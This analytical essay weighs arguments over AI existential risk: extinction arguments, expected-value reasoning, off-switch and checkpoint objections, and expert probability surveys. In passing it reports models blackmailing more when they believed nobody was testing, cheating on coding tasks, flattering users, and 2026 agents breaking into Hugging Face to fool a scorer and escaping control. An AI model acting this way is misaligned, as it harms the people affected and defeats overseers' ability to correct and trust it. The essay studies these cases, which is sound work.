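The nearest thing Barnett and colleagues found was a list in the book's online appendix. It includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in an experiment, another that cheated on programming tasks, a period when the chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate, so the list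 fits a theory of human drives at least as well.

They are right about this, because evidence favours one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. Suppose the chance that some model would attempt blackmail in an experiment was 90 per cent under the alien-drives theory and 80 per cent under the human-drives theory. Seeing the blackmail should then multiply the odds in favour of alien drives by only 90/80, or 1.125.

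However, human drives wouldn't make a powerful system safe. A commenter on the essay points out that a person who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's and would probably be selfish. Barnett and colleagues answer part of this in advance by arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making humans more intelligent, ought to accept superintelligent machines with similar morals. But this argument works only if the machines have human restraint as well as human vices, and a list of vices can't show that they do.

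A similar gap appears in the mathematical work. Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown. Thorstad observes that this would help explain why people couldn't switch off a system that was trying to disempower them, but it isn't evidence that any system would try. He also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who separates three meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many cases would fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

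Another commenter defends the experiments, saying they are meant to show that a behaviour is plausible, so dismissing them as artificial misses the point. That is a good defence of the experiments, but it also shows why the critics are right about the appendix, which uses them to support a much stronger claim. The 2026 break-ins are better evidence because nobody scripted them, and they do show that agents will harm outsiders to complete a task. But citing them as evidence that AI will want to rule the world repeats the appendix's mistake of claiming more than the evidence supports.

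### Power on demand

Carlsmith writes in the abstract of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that intelligent agency is "an extremely powerful force", and that making agents much more intelligent than us is playing with fire. Bareis and colleagues complain that almost none of the papers they reviewed on the subject discussed the chips, data centres, money or politics that AI depends on.

Russell's story about a cancer cure, in which a machine gives everyone tumours within weeks, is a good example of what bothers critics, because it gives no hint of how the machine could do this. If it took eight weeks, the machine would have to reach more than 140 million people a day, including people on remote islands and in submarines, before anyone managed to stop it.

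Russell could reply that the story is about a badly chosen goal and would make the same point if the machine had harmed only one hospital's patients. The story does work as a lesson about goals, but when it is used as a reason to fear extinction, it assumes the part of that argument that is hardest to establish.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply more generally by comparing AI to a chess program that is bound to win. But the program is bound to win only because both sides start with the same pieces. If it starts with too few, it will lose to a decent amateur, however well it plays. An AI system would start without an army, a factory or a legal right to own anything, and the chess comparison doesn't show whether intelligence would make up for that.

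LeCun makes the same assumption when arguing that AI can protect people. Koçak and colleagues report his argument that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block it like a spam filter. This assumes that intelligence is enough to provide the defence, but the assistants would also have to be loyal, widely available and switched on, and being clever doesn't guarantee any of that.

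This criticism applies to Russell's story and to the chess comparison, but not to Carlsmith's argument as a whole, because he made disempowerment a separate premise and gave it only a 40 per cent chance. RAND's researchers examined the physical means one by one, as Bareis and colleagues ask.

Bareis and colleagues also overstate their case. Their list of neglected constraints includes inflation, right-wing populism and the rise of the African continent. These might affect when powerful AI arrives or who owns it, but it's hard to see how they would affect whether anyone could control it. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face did gain some power by skill alone, though only over computers.

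### Good behaviour as concealment

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and say that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anybody's good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone. Even if most of the possible motives for sharing biscuits are bad, the sensible conclusion without specific evidence of a plot is that the colleague is being generous.

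Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument when the evidence is an AI's own description of itself. Employers rightly ignore a job applicant's claim to be honest, since honest and dishonest applicants both make it. The biscuit comparison also leaves out some specific evidence. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it concluded the situation was real than when it suspected a test.

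But there is a limit to how much good behaviour anyone can explain away. If good behaviour is exactly as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, then bad behaviour is too, and neither is evidence of danger or safety. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by claiming only that friendliness is "just not very much evidence", which can be true even if bad behaviour is strong evidence. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 2 per cent of conversations and a safe one in 0.1 per cent. A bad conversation is then 20 times as likely with the dangerous model as with the safe one, while a good conversation is only about 1.02 times as likely with the safe model as with the dangerous one. Even so, about 156 good conversations would cancel out a bad one, and people have many millions of conversations with these models.

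They could answer that the conversations aren't independent, because a cunning model would behave well in all of them until it could succeed at something worse. In that case the good conversations would count for very little. But a model that cunning wouldn't have cheated openly at programming or, like Grok, called itself "MechaHitler", so the cases in the appendix would be poor evidence of cunning. It's hard to argue that the same models are both careless enough to reveal their motives and careful enough to hide them.

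The book's claim that developers get only one try raises the same problem, because the only decisive test would come too late to learn from. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sudden jump from harmless AI to unstoppable AI. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle range of power, comparable to that of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't conquer the world. In that range, developers can find faults and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Koçak and colleagues find the same disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The two agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how quickly it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

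The events of summer 2026 support Barnett and colleagues' claim that a middle range exists, since the agents could break into a company but couldn't stop people from shutting them out. The events give little support to their optimism, because what developers observed in that range was worse than most people expected, and OpenAI missed several early signs of it.

One commenter says that if an argument shows logically that a future system would be dangerous, it's silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence yet. He would be right if the premises were certain, but one of them is about what goals training tends to produce, and nobody can settle that by logic.

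The charge of unfalsifiability applies more to how the book presents its theory than to the theory itself. Researchers could test a prediction that models will behave worse when they are convinced that nobody is watching and that they have something to gain. The critics' alternative theory, that AI has "human drives", could also explain nearly any result, because humans have done almost everything, from nursing strangers to genocide.

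### Parables in place of data

In the chapter where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will have the wrong goals, Barnett and colleagues counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink. They found "effectively zero" empirical research there. One of the book's three parts is a fictional story about an AI named Sable.

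Its authors also use comparisons outside the stories. When told that AI might improve slowly enough for people to adapt, they answer that it wouldn't matter how slowly a captive dragon grew up. Once the dragons were mature, "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we don't know whether raising them slowly would help. The objection is fair, since the dragons' behavior is invented.

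*Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes a more useful comparison with drivers, who are going to many different places but almost all need to stop for fuel. This shows clearly why different agents might want the same things. But drivers buy the fuel they need and carry on, and hardly any of them try to seize the refinery. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a system with an unlimited goal never has enough resources. That may be true, but then the argument depends on how many systems will have unlimited goals, which the comparison doesn't show.

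The comparison with evolution deserves more attention because it concerns an actual process. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain far less information than its brain and nothing it learned during its life. So selection influences motives indirectly, by building a brain that then learns on its own. But training adjusts every weight in the network whose behaviour developers care about. Barnett and colleagues therefore think a child's upbringing is a closer match to training. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

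This is a good reason to expect training to work better than evolution did, but it doesn't show that "you do get what you train for", as they put it. Training could adjust every weight in the coin-collecting system, and the system still learned to run to the wrong place, so fine control over the weights doesn't give control over what a system will do in a new situation.

Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. Known physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has a comparable law that rules out controlling AI. The rest of his argument is clearer without the comparison. As Koçak and colleagues set it out, he reasons that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a fault, which no software has ever done. The weak point is that a perfect record is necessary only if any single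 fault could be fatal.

Enthusiasts for AI are no more careful. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk's statement in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity" and Sam Altman's claim a few months later that we had already passed it. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Applying the term to AI assumes that there is a point of no return, which someone would first have to show.

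The critics use analogies too, including ones to biscuits, Microsoft and child-rearing, and Klainerman relies on one between AI and the laboratory synthesis of life. Rejecting all analogies would therefore weaken both sides' arguments. An analogy should be judged by whether the two things are alike in the respect that the conclusion depends on. By that standard, the complaint is fair for the comparisons with dragons and the perpetual motion machine, and partly fair for the one with evolution. The complaint also applies to the book as a whole, because a reader will remember several stories from it and very few measurements.

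### A small chance of an enormous loss

The last move makes a small probability of catastrophe seem more important without increasing it. Suppose there were a one in a million chance that AI would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths, meaning the average if the same gamble were repeated many times, would be 8,000. This is a serious loss, but it is smaller than the number of people killed in road accidents each week.

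If extinction would also prevent 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the world's present population. This is 1.25 million times larger than the previous figure, and the increase comes entirely from the assumption about future lives, not from any new evidence about AI.

Bostrom has made this kind of calculation in earnest. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes his claim that cutting existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed 10^16 future lives, which he called conservative because it ignored space travel and minds that run on computers. If we count only people alive today, the same reduction is worth 80 lives.

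The larger figure also requires humanity to last 100 million years, because 10^16 lives would take that long at ten billion lives a century. If people faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction in every century, surviving this one would bring only about nine more on average, or 90 billion lives. The ten billion expected deaths would then shrink to about 90,000. The larger figure therefore depends on the danger falling to something like one in a million per century and staying there. Thorstad calls this kind of belief the "time of perils" hypothesis, and thinks its supporters have not given enough evidence for it.

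The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, because even a 1 per cent chance that the stakes are extremely high makes them high on average. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes much further. He gives a 0.01 per cent chance to a future of 10^52 happy people and concludes that reducing existential risk by one part in 10^20 would create 10^28 extra lives.

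Calculations like this invite an objection called Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky himself named. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to save a thousand lives. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer to 10^30 lives. Unless your doubts grow as fast as his promises, he can always name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, even if they can't say exactly what. Similarly, someone who imagines a future with enough lives in it can make almost any precaution against AI look worthwhile, however unlikely it is to help.

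Thorstad develops the objection in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be dreadful, he argues, but nobody should spend money to prevent it. People can invent any number of such futures, but at most a hundred incompatible ones could each have a 1 per cent chance. Most must therefore be far less likely, and anyone who gives a particular future as much as a 1 per cent chance needs to argue for it.

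Yetter-Chappell answers that the carols are far less believable than a long and safe future, and that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove a particular number. He says people start with different views of what is plausible, so Thorstad can't just declare that the other side has to do all the persuading. Yetter-Chappell is right that calling a hypothesis inconclusive doesn't make its probability negligible. Thorstad is also right that 1 per cent is a substantial claim, and that an argument can't keep repeating it without becoming much less probable. If an argument needs eight independent assumptions, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance that all of them hold is one in 10^16.

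Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, though their thresholds vary from one in 100,000 to one in 2 quadrillion. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that ordinary precautions often address small risks. The chance of dying on a 500-mile drive is about one in a million, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. They suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe were extinction, the money would save an expected 80,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each. Many governments pay far more than that to prevent a road death. The calculation doesn't count future generations, but it is only useful if there is some reason to believe the 1 in 100,000 estimate.

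Proponents who think catastrophe fairly likely have a simpler reply. A 5 per cent chance that everyone will die means 400 million expected deaths, and Coxon's 10 per cent means 800 million. Those figures are alarming even without counting future generations. Thorstad agrees that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century would be frightening on many moral views, including his own. The charge therefore applies only to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities. Proponents who think the probability is large still have to defend their estimates, which the calculation of expected deaths takes as given.

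### Which versions of the concern need these moves?

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain extinction depends on more of the disputed steps than any other version of the argument. They treat mild misbehaviour as evidence of alien motives, assume that superior intelligence would decide who wins, discount most friendly behaviour and rely heavily on stories. They do not rely on tiny probabilities. Without the disputed steps, their case still gives a reason to worry that training will produce goals nobody intended, but not to be nearly sure that everyone will die.

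By contrast, arguments that a one in a million risk should outweigh most other problems can rest on modest claims about what AI will do, because their conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined future. People who make these arguments also treat that future as likely enough to count, often with little more evidence than that it is conceivable.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on any of the six, although someone could make them while choosing the probabilities. They would be most likely to assume that intelligence brings power when estimating the probability of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment relies on ordinary competition, not on hidden motives or brilliant strategy. Its weak point is the step from claiming that a decline could happen to claiming that it will.

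The concern that machine learning could help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon does not depend on any of these moves. How these weapons cause harm is already known, and researchers can measure how much a model helps someone build one. The argument comes closer to the pattern when a writer goes from a million deaths to extinction without explaining what would happen to the survivors.

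The concern that AI agents will do more damage as they become more capable also does not depend on any of them. Klainerman, who calls predictions that AI will soon kill us all irresponsible, separates them from "serious concerns about how AI is presently used". Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Reward hacking may have sounded fairly mild when they published this in November 2025, eight months before about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to fool a scorer.

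## Do the common reasons for dismissing the risk hold up?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people who dismiss the risk mostly make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where they don't have to list their premises. The researchers rewrote three popular objections as formal arguments and checked each step, taking "existential risk" to mean mainly extinction. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so their conclusions need checking too.

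### Distraction from present harms

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and fake images. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

Swoboda and colleagues give the argument two premises. The first is that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

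Both premises are weak. Funding for generative AI grew to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually play down the risks. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Even if all four effects were real, people can attend to more than one problem.

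The evidence on public opinion is better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about the threat to humanity raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms.

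One result did suggest that headlines about extinction distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

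Extinction also got little news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about harms from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Half covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7 per cent covered existential risk, too few to have crowded out much coverage of other harms. The model made mistakes, but probably not enough to close a gap that wide. These measurements all predate September 2026, when Coxon's warning brought extinction far more coverage, so the balance may have changed.

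*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' priorities, which can differ from public concern and news coverage. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, but that was in 2023.

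Concern about AI's present harms and concern about existential risk sometimes conflict. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give the example of a ban on releasing powerful models openly, which might help to contain a rogue system but could also protect monopolies and make AI less transparent. They add that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year. In other cases the two concerns support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. Campaigners who fear extinction may also do better by talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages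 describe lost jobs or damage to mental health.

The distraction argument is therefore a reasonable basis for examining the downsides of particular policies. It isn't evidence about the size of the risk, because a true warning also takes attention away from other things.

### Human frailty

Other critics think the danger comes from people. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". On this view, AI does serious harm only when somebody is careless, gullible, greedy or malicious.

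In Swoboda and colleagues' version, the argument starts from the premise that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and we have good reasons to reduce them anyway. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

That last step is the weakest. People need to know which failings matter, and they often find out by studying the scenarios they would skip if they accepted the argument. The break-in at Hugging Face resulted from ordinary mistakes, but few people knew beforehand how dangerous it was to let agents leave one another messages.

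The starting premise is also doubtful. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but if every accident with a machine counts as human frailty, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help us decide what to fix.

The argument is also less reassuring than its supporters suggest, since nobody knows how to eliminate greed or carelessness. Better rules also won't stop experts from making mistakes. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about AI that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

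The critics are right that many of the remedies are ordinary. Checking a test's network settings and giving a model correct instructions would have prevented much of the trouble in 2026, and both are worth doing whether or not machines ever seek power.

### Checkpoints and the off switch

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one." Richards and colleagues, a Google vice-president and three academics in Montreal, argue that a superintelligence couldn't destroy humanity without passing several points where people could stop it.

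Swoboda and colleagues list five steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. People would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let the system get access to weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to switch it off. The argument's key premise is that people can intervene at any of these points, and its conclusion is that they can therefore prevent the catastrophe.

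This premise is true only if people recognise the checkpoint when they reach it and can get everyone else to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, but only if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

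Five checkpoints are much safer than one if they fail independently. If people had an even chance of stopping a dangerous system at each one, they would let it through all five once in 32 times. But a race between companies or countries could be so intense that people let the system through every checkpoint. If there were a 50 per cent chance of such a race, the chance of the system getting through all five would be just over one in two.

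Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are nearly useless, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons, sway public opinion and hide copies of itself. They wrongly assume, as Russell does in his cancer story, that intelligence supplies whatever power is needed. AI still depends on people for its electricity and hardware, and Richards and colleagues point out that robotics is developing far more slowly than software. Stolen money and passwords wouldn't quickly end that dependence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, people will also have more time to notice what is happening.

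Richards and colleagues go too far when they infer that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it needed us. Its need for workers would be a reason to keep some people alive, but not to leave them in charge.

The off switch is the best-known checkpoint. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, imagined an AI system trying to kill everyone and asked, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because of misuse. His 2016 prediction has held so far, since people shut out the agents that escaped in 2026.

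An off switch works if people notice the problem, know which computers to stop and can manage without them. Copies running elsewhere would make it harder to know which computers to stop, although the largest models need so much specialised hardware that there are few places they could run undetected. Even if no AI system acted against people, hospitals, payments and power grids might come to rely on AI. Turning it off could then kill people, and officials would hesitate.

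Richards and colleagues also argue that "AI cannot physically hunt us". They accept that a system without a body could still try to persuade people to act for it, and suggest training people to spot manipulation, as companies do with fraudulent emails. Training might stop clumsy attempts, but it wouldn't help if a government had deliberately connected the system to its weapons, which they agree would be alarming even without superintelligence.

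The checkpoint argument gives good grounds for doubting that AI could cause extinction while it still needs human labour. People can also use it to work out what to watch for, but it can't establish that they will stop in time.

### Too clever for a foolish goal

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre, told El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how good a system is at achieving goals doesn't determine what its goals are.

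Mitchell may still be right about systems that learn from human writing, but that would be because of how developers trained them, and researchers would have to test for it in each new system. In the same interview she called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", but her own prediction is also speculative because it is about the motives of a machine that nobody has built.

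### Earlier false alarms

In a public debate with Bengio and others, LeCun listed old fears that now look silly. Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and some people believed that train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar argument in an essay that goes back to the myth of Prometheus. They seem to reason that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, so people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

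The best reply is that this argument suffers from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that got through some filter. A list of false alarms like LeCun's, which includes writing, printing and trains, leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about airships, asbestos and several pesticides. To find out how often such warnings are wrong, you would have to count the correct ones too.

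If a warning of human extinction had proved correct, nobody would be alive to look back on it. Every such warning in the historical record would therefore be a false alarm, however dangerous the technologies had been. The record is more useful for lesser disasters, which leave people to remember them.

Even a fair count of past warnings might not be very reassuring. If 19 out of 20 warnings about new technologies proved false, a 1 in 20 chance of being true would still be far too high to ignore when the warning is that everyone could die.

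Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, makes a narrower argument based on the tech industry's record of failed predictions. Bill Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and fifteen years ago Elon Musk promised a man on Mars within ten years. Jones adds that industry leaders have warned for years about mass unemployment and loss of control, and writes, "None of that has come to pass."

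The failed promises are a good reason to distrust the industry's dates. They can't refute the forecast by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent or more, because he made it only a month before Jones wrote. Jones is also too dismissive about loss of control, because OpenAI had briefly lost control of hundreds of its agents that July.

### Who gains from the warnings?

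Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when AI insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio makes much the same argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

Others suspect that warnings about the risk serve a political purpose. In The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accuses companies such as Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to their own advantage, by using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the same accusation.

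A company's motive for warning of disaster can make its warning weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. If the company would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, we learn almost nothing from it. The motive therefore matters most when the company's word is our only evidence, and much less for findings that outsiders such as AISI have made themselves, or for an argument like Carlsmith's, which anyone can check.

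Marketing is also a poor explanation for some of the people who give these warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Bengio is an academic. Fortune describes Coxon's resignation as part of a series that began with Hinton's and included two departures from OpenAI in May 2024. People who resign may want attention or have a grudge, but they have little reason to advertise their former employer's products.

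It isn't clear that fear is good for sales, either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the companies as "in full panic" and worried that the public disliked AI even before September's warnings. *Panikmache der KI-Firmen*, in the German newspaper taz, suggests the warnings may be a marketing strategy to draw attention to stock-market flotations, but also mentions that OpenAI had postponed its flotation because of safety concerns. It is hard to explain that delay as a way of promoting the flotation.

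Sceptics can have interests too. When LeCun made his accusation, he still worked for Meta, whose open models the rules might have restricted. Having an interest doesn't make either him or Anthropic wrong.

The suspicion of regulatory capture is most useful when applied to particular proposals, since a company can give a true warning and recommend a remedy that mainly hurts its competitors. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender makes a related complaint about whom journalists treat as experts. She says they believe people in the industry too readily, and ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics. She has a point, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on epidemics or war.

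### Refuting an argument and showing that the risk is low

Finding a flaw in an argument for danger removes one reason to believe in the danger, but any other reasons remain. Showing that the risk is low requires reasons to expect safety.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. He also thinks most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, but he calls Coxon's account of the thinking inside AI companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". If Marcus is right, we have less reason to trust Coxon's dates, but we still don't know how dangerous AI would be if it advanced more slowly.

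Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and give reasons from biology. One species wipes out another, they say, by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, since people supply its resources, it can't hunt, and its carbon emissions are small.

This is the right kind of argument, but it describes only the present. Richards and colleagues concede that if machines ran every mine, factory and power station, a superintelligence might decide that people were a drain on resources and kill them. They expect that to remain impossible for the foreseeable future, but this is a forecast about robotics and the economy, which biology can't support. One of their examples also counts against them. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to wipe out three-quarters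 of all species, and Richards and colleagues cite this to show that superior intelligence doesn't decide such events. But if plants could do that without intelligence or hostility, the lack of a hostile superintelligence is not much of a guarantee of safety.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests air travel as a crude standard, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. Richards and colleagues' case falls far short of showing that the risk from AI is that small. Price also warns against trusting confident managers. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

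Richards and colleagues would call this a version of Pascal's wager, in which a bad enough outcome justifies action however unlikely it is. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. His principle sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, but it doesn't imply that the risk should come before everything else. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, and object only to making the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They and Price disagree mainly about how much other work governments should give up to address it.

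## How likely is it, and how can a reader judge?

Price's comparison with air travel is useful only if we have some idea how likely an AI catastrophe is, but estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. People in the field call such an estimate a "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

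Many of these estimates cover different periods or assume different conditions. Klainerman lists three that AI researchers gave around September 2026. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent, without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. One person could believe all three if, for example, they thought there was a one in five chance of getting neither regulation nor a slowdown. Williams' figure would then add 14 per cent to the total risk within three years, which fits Hubinger's estimate, and the danger in later years could bring the total up to Irving's.

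### What larger groups have estimated

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of people who published in leading AI conferences and journals. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, of whom 1,321 answered the most general question about extinction. AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The answers are too old to reflect the break-ins of 2026.

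In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, says 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages between June and October. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the superforecasters' figures for AI. The institute also surveyed a standing panel in May and June 2026 and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

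Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
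| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | About 3% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | The Irish Times |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
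| 272 experts, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, by late 2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 | Saeri and colleagues |

The first two rows are the most famous. Because they include disempowerment, they don't give the chance that AI will kill everyone.

Researchers also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. In the December 2024 figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers gave estimates of 1 per cent or below and another quarter gave estimates of 25 per cent or above. Hanania points out that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but here there isn't one. Researchers can also think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something else. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential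 risk as their main concern.

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did, even after months of deliberation. The superforecasters earned their record mostly by forecasting events a few months or years away. The experts know more about AI, but some of them may have chosen the field because they were already worried. Neither group has a record on extinction, so it isn't obvious whom to believe. The estimates also depend heavily on the level of harm, since the superforecasters thought AI more than five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone.

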